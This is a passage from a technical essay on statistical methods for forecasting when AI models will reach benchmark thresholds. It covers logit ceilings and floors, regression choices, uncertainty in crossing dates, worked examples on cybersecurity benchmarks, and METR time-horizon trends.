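The link function does not affect whether a model has passed a given score. If a safety framework treated 80% on some test as a warning sign, a model that scored 83% would have passed that threshold on any scale that preserves order.

The extrapolated date depends on the link function. Suppose the best score on a benchmark was 20% a year ago and is 40% today. The table gives the number of years from today until the score reaches three higher levels, if the trend is a straight line under each of four link functions. The normal link uses the cumulative curve of the normal distribution, and the clipped line is a straight line in percentages that stops at 100%.

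| Link function | 80% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clipped line | 2.0 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| Normal | 1.9 | 3.2 | 4.4 |
| Logistic | 1.8 | 3.4 | 5.1 |
| Gompertz | 2.5 | 5.1 | 8.0 |

The dates for 80% are within about eight months of each other, but those for 99% differ by five years. Lewis's objection therefore matters most for forecasts of near-perfect scores. A forecaster who can set a warning level in the middle of the scale avoids much of the problem.

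The objection also matters less for forecasts of scores than for claims about progress. A line in C and the matching exponential in K predict the same scores on the same dates, so the forecaster doesn't have to decide whether C or K is the true measure of capability. The forecast only requires the trend to continue in the same form, which later scores can test. The claim that AI progress has doubled in speed is stronger, because it requires equal intervals on the scale to represent equal amounts of progress.

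### How well the simple equation fits

Ho and colleagues chose their equation for its simplicity. They reasoned that a score should rise roughly in proportion to capability, except where the benchmark is far too easy or too hard, and that the change between these ranges should be smooth. They knew that no single number captures everything an AI model can do, but wanted to see whether the simplest version would be informative.

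The logistic curve predicts scores fairly well. R², the share of the variation in scores that a formula accounts for, averaged 0.71 on benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 0.81 on those with more than 40. The typical error was about 10 percentage points. A clipped line did just as well, with an overall R² of 0.868 against 0.864 for the logistic curve, so we can't tell from these data which link function is right. The estimated rate of progress was fairly stable. When the researchers repeatedly dropped benchmarks at random, the median rate was 0.54 units a year on their original scale, against 0.55 with all benchmarks included.

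Evidence for the S-shape is stronger when the horizontal axis can be measured independently of the scores. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) plots scores against the logarithm of the computing power used in a model's initial training. It fits curves to the 98th percentile of scores on six benchmarks, using thousands of models with publicly available weights, to estimate the score attainable with a given amount of computing power. A logistic (S-shaped) curve with an adjustable floor and ceiling predicted the scores of the next period's models about as well as a more flexible curve. On four of the benchmarks, the share of later models below the fitted curve stayed within two percentage points of the intended 98%. In mathematics, the attainable score kept rising for the same amount of computing power, so a curve fitted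 to one period was soon too low.

There is less evidence on how scores change over time, which forecasters need to predict dates. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) fitted a straight line, a logistic curve and a Gompertz curve to the best score to date on five benchmarks. The logistic curve fit best for MMLU (general knowledge) and GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science), the straight line for two mathematics benchmarks, and the Gompertz curve for HumanEval (programming). Each series had only 7 to 10 points. Krakauer compared the fits by AIC, a measure that penalizes extra parameters, and the logistic and Gompertz curves were within 1.3 of each other on every benchmark. Statisticians usually consider a difference of less than about 2 too small to favor either curve. Yet in the example above, the two curves reach 99% about three years apart.

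Krakauer also found signs that a single number may describe AI models less well than it used to. Among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, one common factor accounted for 92% of the variation in scores on four benchmarks. Among four models released from September 2024 onward, the figure was 64%, but with so few models the decline could easily be chance. Ho and colleagues saw specialization in individual scores, with Claude models tending to do better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that requires interpreting images.

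Specialization matters because each capability threshold concerns a particular field, where skill may not rise at the same rate as C. Epoch AI publishes separate indexes for some fields, including one for cybersecurity that draws on 34 additional benchmarks. These indexes can show that a model is unusually strong in a field. But Epoch's *Domain-specific ECI* warns against using them for long-term trends, because Epoch scales them all to rise at the same overall pace as the general index.

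## Ceilings, floors and noise in bounded scores

A straight line in logits assumes that a perfect model would score 100%. When faulty tasks hold the effective ceiling below that, a curve that heads for 100% is the wrong one to fit. Write L for the ceiling, as a fraction. The corrected transform is

ln(f/(L−f))

which compares the tasks a model solves with the solvable tasks it still fails. Blackman made the same correction for markets in which some buyers never switch. Dividing the score by L and taking the ordinary logit gives the same number.

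At low scores the correction hardly matters. A rise from 10% to 20% covers 0.81 logits if the ceiling is 100% and 0.82 if it is 92%. Near the ceiling it matters a great deal. Suppose the best score rose from 70% to 90% over the past year, and the corrected logit will rise by the same amount next year:

| Ceiling L | Logit of 90% | Past year's gain in logits | Forecast score in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
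| 100% | 2.2 | 1.35 | 97.2% |
| 95% | 2.9 | 1.86 | 94.2% |
| 92% | 3.8 | 2.65 | 91.9% |

If L is 94%, the curve never reaches 95%, because L−f would be negative there. A forecast date for 95% is therefore meaningless, but a forecaster using the ordinary logit would still get one.

Overlooking a ceiling can also make steady progress look like a slowdown. Suppose the true ceiling is 95% and the corrected logit rises by exactly 1 a year, starting from 0. The ordinary logit then rises by 0.92, 0.81, 0.62, 0.38 and 0.19 in successive years. Someone who plotted it might conclude that AI progress had slowed to a fifth of its earlier speed.

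### Estimating the ceiling

One way to estimate L is to check the tasks. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into an index and adjusts two of them for tasks that may be impossible.

CyberGym has 1,507 known software vulnerabilities. A model reads a description of each one and must make the program crash without crashing the repaired version. Epoch AI found that about 5% of the descriptions were too vague, so it set the ceiling at 95%, but it suspects the true ceiling is lower. The prompt does not make clear that the model must use the vulnerability described, and Anthropic reported that leading models cause a crash at least 95% of the time when any vulnerability counts. Claude Opus 4.6's score of 74% converts to 1.3 logits if the ceiling is 95%, but to 2.5 if the ceiling is 80%.

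ExploitGym tests whether models can turn 898 vulnerabilities into attacks that run code of the attacker's choice. Its creators told Epoch AI that 60–70% of the vulnerabilities probably allow this, so Epoch AI set the ceiling at 65%, or about 584 tasks. Its results changed little when it tried other ceilings of 50% or more. This check is worth copying when the ceiling is known only roughly, as it was here.

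Even people who know a benchmark well can underestimate its faults. When Epoch AI released FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, the estimated error rate was 7%. In October 2025, Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* used 10% to be conservative. In May 2026, a notice in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The corrected version followed in June and addressed errors in 42% of the problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*.

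Some of those errors may not have made a problem unsolvable, so the old ceiling was not necessarily 58%. But the discovery undermines an estimate in the October article. Epoch AI had estimated that the models available then would never solve about 30% of the problems, however often they tried. It subtracted 10 points for errors and concluded that 20% of the benchmark was probably beyond them. If a third of the problems were faulty, subtracting them from the 30% leaves nothing.

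Vague tasks can lower a ceiling even when the answer key is right. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, defines a task's reliability ceiling as the share of the uncertainty about the desired output that the prompt resolves, and proves that no model of any size can exceed it. Part of the shortfall comes from missing information that someone could add to the prompt, such as a fuller description of a vulnerability. The rest comes from matters of taste and is permanent. Majumdar found that on most writing benchmarks the best models bunched together well below the maximum score, while on the mathematics benchmarks where models bunched, the top scores were nearly perfect. The theory helps explain why ceilings differ, but it measures them in units of information, so it does not give a value for L.

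### Fitting the ceiling to the scores

The alternative is to estimate L from the data, along with the slope and midpoint. Krakauer's S-curves, fitted to record scores, have ceilings of 94% for MMLU, 92% for GPQA Diamond and an impossible 104% for HumanEval.

Later models have scored above the fitted ceiling for GPQA Diamond. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* gives GPT-6 Astra 96.3%. Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* (2026) lists at least eleven models above 92%, led by Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview with 95.45%. That model dates from February 2026, after Krakauer's data ended in December 2025 and two months before the paper came out. A forecaster who trusted the fitted ceiling when the data ended would have wrongly ruled out a score of 95%.

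No model on the leaderboard of LLM Stats, a site that collects benchmark results, has passed the MMLU ceiling. The highest score is GPT-5's 92.5%. But much stronger models have come out since GPT-5's release in August 2025, so developers have probably stopped reporting MMLU. The evidence for a ceiling was also thin, because a straight line with no ceiling fitted Krakauer's seven MMLU points almost as well as the logistic curve, with an AIC of 27.0 against 25.9.

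Fitted ceilings are unreliable because they depend heavily on the last few scores. Scores of 50%, 70% and 83% at yearly intervals lie on a logistic curve with a ceiling of 94%. If the last score were 85%, the ceiling would be 102%. That two-point difference is about one standard error on a 400-task benchmark. When a short series has only begun to bend, it is safer to take the ceiling from a check of the tasks, or to run the forecast with several values, than to estimate it from the scores.

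### Guessing and zero scores

Some benchmarks have a floor above zero. Each MMLU question has four options, according to Our World in Data's *Highest MMLU score achieved by an AI model, by country of origin*, so a model that guesses at random scores about 25%. With a floor g, the transform becomes

ln((f−g)/(L−f))

With a floor of 25% and a ceiling of 100%, a rise from 30% to 40% increases the floor-corrected logit by 1.25 but the ordinary logit by only 0.44. Ignoring the floor therefore hides most of the early progress and makes the later rise look like an acceleration. The corrected logit is undefined for scores at or below 25%.

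On tasks that are almost impossible to solve by guessing, such as writing a working attack, the floor is close to zero and weak models often score exactly 0%. The logit of zero is undefined, so a common fix is to add half a success and half a failure before computing it. This gives −4.4 for a model that solves none of 40 tasks, but −6.7 for one that solves none of 400. The result mostly reflects the size of the test, so a trend line that starts from it will have a largely arbitrary slope.

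A score of zero also reveals little about how far a model is from success. If a model's true success rate is p, the chance that it fails all n independent attempts is (1−p)^n. After 40 failures in 40 attempts, the true rate could still be as high as 7% at the usual 95% confidence level, so the model could be anywhere below −2.6 on the logit scale.

Long tasks make this worse because a model gets no credit for the steps it completes. If a task has ten steps that must all succeed, a model that manages each step 10% of the time and one that manages each step half the time will both score about zero, since even the better one completes only one run in 1,024. Epoch AI used the example of the better model to explain a limitation of an experiment in which it gave GPT-5 a hundred more attempts at each of ten FrontierMath problems that no model had solved. Every attempt failed, but Epoch AI noted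 that such a test can't distinguish an impossible problem from one with a small chance of success. A model that manages each of ten steps half the time would need 709 attempts for an even chance of solving the problem once.

CyScenarioBench, from the security company Irregular, counts only cyberattack scenarios that a model completes from start to finish. Epoch AI lists scores of 0% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Meta's Muse Spark. Anthropic's models scored 16.6% (Opus 4.8), 29.2% (Mythos Preview) and 36.7% (Mythos 5, released in June 2026). These models come from different developers, so they don't form a single trend. But a forecaster with only the two zeros could not have said whether a score of 30% was months or years away.

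Partial credit recovers some of the missing information. ExploitBench awards up to 16 points for each vulnerability, depending on how much control over the program the model gains. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Cybench* reports the share of subtasks that eight older models solved on each of 40 hacking challenges. On one challenge, that share was still 0%. Partial credit also changes what the score measures, because a model may earn many points for early steps without ever completing an attack.

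### Sampling error on the logit scale

To convert the standard error of a score p on n tasks, √(p(1−p)/n), to logits, multiply it by the slope of the logit function, which is 1/p + 1/(1−p), or 1/(p(1−p)). The result is

SE(logit) ≈ 1/√(np(1−p))

The square of this is 1/(successes) + 1/(failures), so the error is large whenever either count is small. Cybench and CVE-Bench, another cybersecurity benchmark, both have 40 tasks. On a test of that size:

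| Score | Standard error in percentage points | Standard error in logits |
|---|---|---|
| 35% | 7.5 | 0.33 |
| 82% | 6.1 | 0.41 |
| 97% | 2.7 | 0.93 |

Of the three scores, 97% looks the most precise in percentages but is by far the least precise in logits. Going from 20 to 21 solved tasks out of 40 adds 0.10 logits, while going from 38 to 39 adds 0.72, and solving the 40th makes the logit infinite. The formula also becomes unreliable this close to 100%, because a model with a true success rate of 97% has a 30% chance of solving all 40 tasks.

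A ceiling below 100% adds to the noise, because fewer solvable tasks remain unsolved. On 400 tasks, a score of 90% has a standard error of 0.17 logits if every task is solvable. If the ceiling is 92%, the model has failed only 8 of the 368 solvable tasks, and the standard error is 0.36 logits. Mistaking a 92% ceiling for 93% also shifts the estimate by 0.41 logits.

### Fitting a line through noisy logits

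Ordinary least squares, the standard way to fit a straight line, treats every point as equally reliable. On a 40-task benchmark, the logit of a 97% score has nearly eight times the variance of the logit of a 35% score, so it should get about an eighth of the weight. The latest scores are usually the highest, so these noisy points tend to fall at the end of the series, where they have more influence on the slope than points in the middle.

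Binomial regression (also called logistic regression) avoids the problem by never taking the logit of a score. It assumes that a model released at time t solves each task with probability p = 1/(1+e^(−(a+bt))). The fitted values of a and b are those that make the observed numbers of solved and failed tasks most probable. Each score counts roughly in proportion to np(1−p), where n is the number of tasks, and scores of 0% and 100% cause no difficulty.

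For example, suppose models released a year apart solve 8, 20 and 32 of 40 tasks, and a fourth solves 38, 39 or 40. The slopes, in logits a year, are:

| Fourth score | Least squares on logits | Binomial regression |
|---|---|---|
| 38 of 40 | 1.44 | 1.42 |
| 39 of 40 | 1.65 | 1.51 |
| 40 of 40 | Undefined | 1.62 |

One extra task changes the least-squares slope more than twice as much as it does the binomial slope. A forecaster can build a floor g and a ceiling L into the regression by setting p = g + (L−g)/(1+e^(−(a+bt))).

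Binomial regression, however, accounts only for the sampling error that comes from testing a limited number of tasks. Models also scatter around a trend because developers differ in methods, budgets and priorities. On CyberGym's 1,507 tasks, the sampling error of a 74% score is only 1.1 percentage points, but the curve that Ho and colleagues fitted to many benchmarks typically missed the actual scores by about 10 points. A binomial fit to large benchmarks will therefore give error bars that are far too narrow.

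Beta regression estimates the scatter from the data. It treats each score as a random draw with mean p and variance p(1−p)/(1+φ), where a larger φ means less scatter. A typical miss of 10 points around a score of 50% corresponds to φ = 24, the same scatter that sampling error alone would produce on a test of 25 tasks. Beta regression also works for averages of partial credit, which are not counts of successes. It can't handle scores of exactly 0% or 100%, so the forecaster has to move those slightly inward or model them separately. For a short series of scores from large benchmarks, I expect the extra scatter to matter more than the exact weights.

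### Biases in the scores themselves

Regression can't correct scores that are systematically too high or whose meaning changes over time. Forecasters often plot the best score to date, as Krakauer did, but that score is partly luck. Suppose five models each have a true success rate of 82% on tasks like those in a 40-task test. If their errors are independent, the best of the five will score about 89% on average. In practice, the models attempt the same tasks, so their errors are partly shared and the bias is smaller. But the bias grows as developers release more models, which makes the trend too steep. A lucky record also stays on the graph until another model beats it, and the resulting plateau can make a fitted curve show a ceiling that isn't there.

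Elicitation can change a model's score. GPT-5 scored 25% on FrontierMath with Epoch AI's usual limit on how much text it could process, and 29% with a limit ten times as high. Some of that gain may be luck, since the standard error was about 2.6 points and the model had exceeded the old limit on only 3% of problems. The number of attempts made a larger difference. GPT-5 solved 29% of the problems in one attempt and 46% at least once in 32 attempts, a gap of 0.74 logits. On a benchmark whose logit rises by 1 a year, switching from one attempt to 32 would look like nearly nine months of progress.

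Developers don't always explain such differences. In a comment under the LessWrong post *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, Epoch AI pointed out that OpenAI's announcements of o3 and o3-mini each gave two FrontierMath scores, one of 10% or less and one of 25% or more. Epoch AI measured 11% for o3-mini and did not know what explained the higher scores. On GPQA Diamond, by contrast, Epoch AI found that seven developers' own scores were all within one standard error of its measurements.

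Most benchmarks in the cybersecurity data allow one attempt, but one of Anthropic's allows 8 and OpenAI's allow 12 or 16. These differences do little harm if each benchmark keeps the same rule throughout, because the difficulty fitted for each benchmark accounts for them. When OpenAI rebuilt its set of hacking challenges between o3 and GPT-5, Epoch AI treated the old and new versions as two benchmarks. It also separated an early version of Mythos Preview from the stronger one that Anthropic gave to outside organizations in April 2026, because testers had published scores for both under one name.

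Contamination raises scores without a matching rise in ability. A model that has memorized a faulty answer key can even score above the effective ceiling. Akhtar and colleagues cite OpenAI's findings on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repair tasks. OpenAI found that many of the tasks models often failed had tests that rejected correct repairs, and that scores increasingly reflected how much of the relevant code a model had seen in training. The faulty tests lowered scores and exposure to the code raised them, so no one could detect either problem from the score alone.

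### Which benchmarks saturate

Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference in saturation between public and private benchmarks, even though keeping test questions secret should limit contamination. Only 4 of their 60 benchmarks were private, so they could easily have missed a real benefit from secrecy. They also found no meaningful difference between multiple-choice and open-ended formats, with about 30 benchmarks in each group.

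Their saturation index rises as the gap between the top models shrinks relative to the noise. It was at least 0.7, which they count as high, for 29 benchmarks, and at least 0.9 for 14 of those. Among benchmarks less than two years old, 43% were saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old. The trend with age was not statistically significant on its own, but age was one of the two most consistent predictors in a regression that included the other properties. Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than others of similar age.

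The other consistent predictor was size; larger benchmarks were less saturated. This follows partly from the formula, because more tasks reduce the estimated noise, which lowers the index. With the earlier example's top scores of 92% and 89%, the index falls from 0.90 on 400 tasks to 0.35 on 40,000. A larger test can separate models that a smaller one can't, but it leaves them no more room to improve before they reach 100%.

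## From a fitted curve to a crossing date

When a forecaster fits a logit line to benchmark scores, the fit gives an intercept a and a slope b, so that logit(score) = a + bt. To find the date on which the score will reach a target, put the target in place of the score and solve for t:

t* = (logit(target) − a)/b

If t is measured from today, a is the logit of today's fitted score, and the formula divides the remaining distance to the target by the speed of progress. If the benchmark has a ceiling L below 100%, the corrected logit applies to both the fit and the target.

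### Why forecasts have a long late tail

The formula gives a single date, but a and b are estimates, so a forecast also needs a range of dates. Dividing by an uncertain slope makes that range lopsided. Suppose the target is 2 logits above the current score and the trend rises by 1 logit a year, with a standard error of 0.3. The central estimate is then 2 years, but a slope one standard error higher gives about 1.5 years and a slope one standard error lower gives about 2.9.

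| True slope, in logits a year | Years until the target |
|---|---|
| 1.6 (two standard errors above the estimate) | 1.25 |
| 1.3 | 1.5 |
| 1.0 (the estimate) | 2.0 |
| 0.7 | 2.9 |
| 0.4 (two standard errors below) | 5.0 |

An error of the same size in the slope brings the date forward by nine months or pushes it back by three years, depending on its direction. With a standard error of 0.6, the range of plausible slopes would include zero and negative values, for which the score never reaches the target, so the range of dates would have no upper limit. A few nearly flat lines put the crossing centuries away, which makes the average of the plausible dates useless, so forecasters report the median and percentiles instead.

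Slope errors also matter more for distant targets. The slopes in the table put the crossing date for a target 1 logit away between 0.6 and 2.5 years from now, and for a target 4 logits away between 2.5 and 10 years from now. An error in the current level matters less, because an error of 0.3 logits moves the date by 0.3 years however distant the target is.

A forecaster can turn a fit into a distribution of dates as follows:

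1. Fit the line by binomial or beta regression.
2. Draw several thousand plausible pairs of a and b. One way is to refit the line to random resamples of the AI models, a procedure called bootstrapping.
3. Solve for t* with each pair, and count flat or falling lines as "never".
4. Report the median date and the range that contains, say, 90% of the dates.

This distribution is for the date when the smooth curve passes the target. The recorded score can pass the target only when a developer releases a model. If leading models arrive every three months and score exactly on the curve, the recorded score will pass the target about six weeks after the curve does, on average.

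### A worked example with Cybench

Cybench consists of 40 hacking challenges from professional competitions. In its analysis of a survey of forecasts for AI progress in 2025, Epoch AI gives the best Cybench score as 35% at the start of that year and 82% at the end. In logits, the score rose from −0.62 to 1.52, a gain of 2.14 in a year. The logit of 90% is 2.20, which is 0.68 higher. At the 2025 rate, a gain of 0.68 takes 0.32 years, or just under four months, so the score would cross 90% in late April 2026.

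With 40 tasks, the standard errors are 0.33 logits for the first score and 0.41 for the second. If the two errors are independent, the slope is 2.14 with a standard error of 0.53. Repeatedly drawing both scores at random from their error ranges and solving for the crossing date gives a median of late April 2026 and a 90% interval from the end of December 2025 to the end of December 2026. The interval begins at the date of the second score because there is about a 5% chance that the model, which scored 82%, already had a true success rate of at least 90%. The interval extends twice as far after the median as before it.

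That interval accounts only for the uncertainty from having just 40 tasks. Models' scores also scatter around any trend. If they typically missed it by 10 percentage points, allowing for that in both Cybench scores would move the late end of the interval to early 2028. Faulty tasks would delay the central date too. If three of the 40 tasks were impossible, the maximum score would be 92.5%, and a curve fitted to the same two scores would reach 90% in August 2026.

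Fitting a line takes at least two scores, but two can't show whether the trend is curved. A forecaster with every record score from 2025 could check for a curve and would estimate the slope more reliably.

### How much the choice of curve matters

The table repeats the Cybench calculation with other curves and shows the same calculations for a benchmark whose score rose from 20% to 50% in the past year. Probit is another name for the normal link. All times are measured from the latest score.

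| Curve | 20% to 50% in a year: time to 90% | Time to 99% | Cybench: time to 90% | Time to 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | 1.6 years | 3.3 years | 3.8 months | 17 months |
| Probit | 1.5 years | 2.8 years | 3.4 months | 13 months |
| Gompertz | 2.2 years | 5.0 years | 4.6 months | 21 months |

The choice of curve moves the crossing date for 90% on Cybench by about five weeks, which is trivial compared with a year-wide interval. For 99%, the curves again give widely different dates, so a forecaster who needs a date for that threshold should run several curves and include the spread in the uncertainty.

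### Six methods and their backtests

In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) compared six ways of predicting the best score that AI models will have reached by a given time. Two of the methods take one step, fitting a logistic curve directly to record scores, with either release date or training compute on the horizontal axis. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations in a model's initial training. The researchers used its logarithm and adjusted it for developers who train small models for unusually long.

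The other four methods first fit a straight line from date or compute to a general measure of capability, then fit a logistic curve from that measure to the benchmark score. One measure is the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a site where users choose which of two models' answers they prefer. The other is the first principal component (PC-1), the weighted combination of benchmark scores that captures the most variation among models.

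If the capability index rises steadily, a two-step forecast is still a straight line in logits over time, but it can use more data. Only the few record-setting models provide data on how fast the frontier is moving, whereas every model with both a rating and a score helps to fit the second curve, which relates the two.

Pimpale and colleagues tested the methods on 38 models and six benchmarks. They sorted the models by release date into four groups of about equal size, fitted each method to the first group and predicted the record scores in the second. They then fitted it to the first two groups and predicted the third, and so on. The table gives the typical error (the root mean square) in percentage points.

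| Route to the benchmark score | From training compute | From release date |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Through Elo | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Through PC-1 | 10.5 | 8.2 |

An error in the score causes an error in the forecast date, and the size of the date error depends on how high the score is. On a benchmark where scores rise by 1 logit a year, a 9.5-point error shifts the date by less than five months between 50% and 59.5%, but by more than nine months between 80.5% and 90%.

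Some of the test windows were only two months long, so the backtests provide little evidence about forecasts made a year or more ahead. The windows also contained few record-setting models, so the ranking of the methods is uncertain.

The researchers used the second-best route, from date through Elo, for their own forecasts because most leading developers no longer publish their training compute and many models lack some of the scores that PC-1 requires. Elo ratings also don't saturate, whereas PC-1 saturates once its benchmarks do. But a rating only has meaning relative to the other models in the pool, so a forecast made through Elo concerns a model that would earn a certain rating against the models of early 2025.

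Forecasting from compute has a further difficulty, because it requires predicting how much compute developers will use. Zhang and colleagues successfully carried compute curves forward to later models, but this doesn't remove the difficulty. They tested the curves only on models within the range of compute they had already fitted, specifically to avoid extrapolating.

### Dated forecasts for three benchmarks

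Pimpale and colleagues applied their method to Cybench, SWE-bench Verified and RE-Bench, a set of open-ended machine-learning research problems. They assumed a ceiling of 100% for the first two benchmarks and 1.67 for RE-Bench, where human experts score 1.

They made separate forecasts for low and high elicitation. For low elicitation, they gave every model the same simple setup, with two command shells, a file editor and a limit of 50 messages. For high elicitation, they added the best results on public leaderboards. Scores can differ greatly between the two. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified in the simple setup and 62.2% in the best public one.

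| Target | Elicitation | Forecast score for January 2026 | Forecast date for the target | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, 90% | High | 87% | March 2026 | October 2025 to September 2027 |
| SWE-bench Verified, 90% | Low | 54% | January 2028 | – |
| Cybench, 90% | High | 66% | December 2026 | April 2026 to April 2029 |
| Cybench, 90% | Low | 55% | June 2027 | – |
| RE-Bench, 1.0 | Low | 0.73 | December 2026 | August 2025 to May 2033 |

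The intervals come from 10,000 bootstrap samples, and all three have a long tail of later dates. The SWE-bench Verified interval extends from 5 months before the central date to 18 months after it. For Cybench, the interval extends from 8 months before to 28 months after, and for RE-Bench, from 16 months before to 77 months after. The RE-Bench interval spans nearly eight years, which makes it of little use for planning safeguards. But its width accurately reflects the limited evidence, since METR had supplied scores for only eight leading models.

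Elicitation moved the SWE-bench Verified date by 22 months, far more than the choice between a logit and a probit curve is likely to. It moved the Cybench date by only six months, probably because few people had yet tried hard to raise Cybench scores. If so, the high-elicitation forecast for Cybench was too low. The researchers also warned that progress might be faster than they forecast, because nearly all their data came from models that predate the reasoning models. The Cybench score at the end of 2025 was 82%, well above the 66% they had forecast.

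### Forecasting a quantity with no maximum

A forecaster can avoid benchmark ceilings until the last step by extrapolating a capability index. Ho and colleagues estimated that the best models' capability rises by 0.55 units a year on their original scale, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67. Their straight line goes from GPT-5's 2.65 to about 4.4 in October 2028. That rise of 1.75 units would take 3.2 years at the central rate, 2.6 at the fastest rate in the interval and 3.9 at the slowest. The slowest rate delays the date only slightly more than the fastest rate brings it forward, because the slope draws on dozens of benchmarks, making it far more certain than one based on two Cybench scores.

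The index equation turns this into a date for a particular benchmark. The benchmark's score reaches a target when capability reaches D + logit(target)/α, where D is the benchmark's difficulty and α its slope. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, ARC-AGI and WeirdML have the same difficulty but different slopes, so a 90% score corresponds to a capability of about 156 on ARC-AGI and 173 on WeirdML. If capability rises 14 points a year, it reaches those two levels about 15 months apart.

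This works less well for new benchmarks, which tend to be the ones people want forecasts for. Most models score near zero on them, where the curve is flat. Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of such benchmarks, which would make the forecast dates too late.

Even an index with no maximum can start rising faster or slower. Ho and colleagues found that a line fitted in September 2024, just before the first reasoning models, would have slightly underestimated progress over the following year. They chose that month because it was close to the worst case for a forecaster. The rate may have changed more since then. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports METR's estimate that capabilities at Anthropic have recently advanced about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of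 roughly 1.3 to 3 times. A threshold 12 months away at the old rate would be 6 months away at the new one, or 4 to 9 months away across that interval.

### How METR measures a time horizon

Time horizons have no maximum either, and their unit, human working time, is easier to interpret than index points. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how the organization measures them:

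1. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt each task and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. Where it has no reliable times, it uses an expert's estimate or the time from a quality check.
2. It runs the AI model six times on each task, with tools and a limit on time and text.
3. It fits a logistic curve to the model's successes and failures, with the human time t on a logarithmic axis: logit(P) = α − β·log₂(t).
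4. It reads the horizon off the curve. At 50% success, this is t = 2^(α/β).

The usual fourfold gap between the 80% and 50% horizons implies a β of about 0.69, so a model's odds of success halve each time the task length doubles. On such a curve, GPT-5's 99% horizon would be 83 seconds. METR doesn't report 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the results.

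A model's chance of success can vary widely between tasks of the same length, even at its 50% horizon. Of the tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest.

To get a crossing date, the forecaster multiplies the doubling time by the number of doublings still needed, log₂(target/current horizon). Going from GPT-5's time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes in August 2025 to a working month of 167 hours takes 6.2 doublings. That puts the crossing date in March 2029 at METR's original estimate of seven months per doubling, or September 2027 at the more recent pace of about four months. The LessWrong post *METR time horizons now 10x year* estimates growth of about tenfold a year, a doubling every 3.6 months, but predicts that the pace will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning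 makes up a large share of developers' compute.

Errors in the horizons themselves affect the crossing date less than errors in the doubling time do. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis accounting for failed human attempts and the small number of people who tried each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. A systematic error in the human times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3, which is only 1.2 doublings, or about five months at the recent pace.

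METR's formula uses the logarithm of human time, so it assumes that each doubling in time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalyzed METR's results for 26 models on 228 tasks. They replaced log₂(t) with a flexible curve shared by all the models, which predicted results on held-out tasks better. The curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a model needs little extra ability to go from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30. Going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, also a factor of ten, is much harder. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially, but a constant doubling time does not represent constant progress in ability.

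Horizons may also be far longer on METR's tasks than on ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons extrapolated from capability scores with figures from inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the extrapolations were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or 20 months at four months each. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon is growing more slowly than the extrapolated one, so this delay would increase over time.

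### Exponential or S-curve?

Extrapolating a doubling time assumes that growth stays exponential. In February 2026, Ge, Bastani and Bastani argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that a plateau was about as plausible. They fitted an S-curve to the horizons of 15 record-setting models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. The curve's inflection point, where growth in hours starts to slow, fell on June 6, 2025. Its mean squared error, a measure of misfit, was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential.

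Ge and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison favors the S-curve, which has three adjustable numbers to the exponential's two. They also fit their curve by minimizing squared errors in the horizon itself, whereas METR minimizes errors in its logarithm. This gives more weight to models with long horizons. Missing GPT-5's horizon by 10% is an error of 14 minutes, while missing GPT-4's 4-minute horizon by 100% is an error of only 4 minutes, which counts for less than a tenth as much when squared. The inflection date therefore depends almost entirely on the last few models, which came out within months of one another.

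METR rejects a logistic trend because it has seen no sign of a slowdown. It also notes that the early part of a logistic curve looks like an exponential, so small changes in the data can produce very different ceilings. A logistic curve with ceiling K falls below the matching exponential by a fraction h/K, where h is the curve's current value. When horizons are at 5% of the ceiling, the gap is 5%, which is too small to see given how much models differ. The gap becomes obvious only when horizons have reached a large fraction of the ceiling, so the lack of a visible slowdown is weak evidence that none is coming.

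Later models provide a direct test of the fitted S-curve. A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) lists horizons of 1 hour 32 minutes for o3, released in April 2025, and 1 hour 50 minutes for Grok 4, released in July. Doubling these gives a ceiling of roughly 3 to 3.7 hours. The Effective Altruism Forum post *I underestimated AI capabilities again* reports horizons of about 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 for Claude Opus 4.6, both above that ceiling. METR added Opus 4.5 to its page on December 19, 2025, about seven weeks before Ge and colleagues' paper, and Opus 4.6 on February 20, 2026, about two weeks after it.

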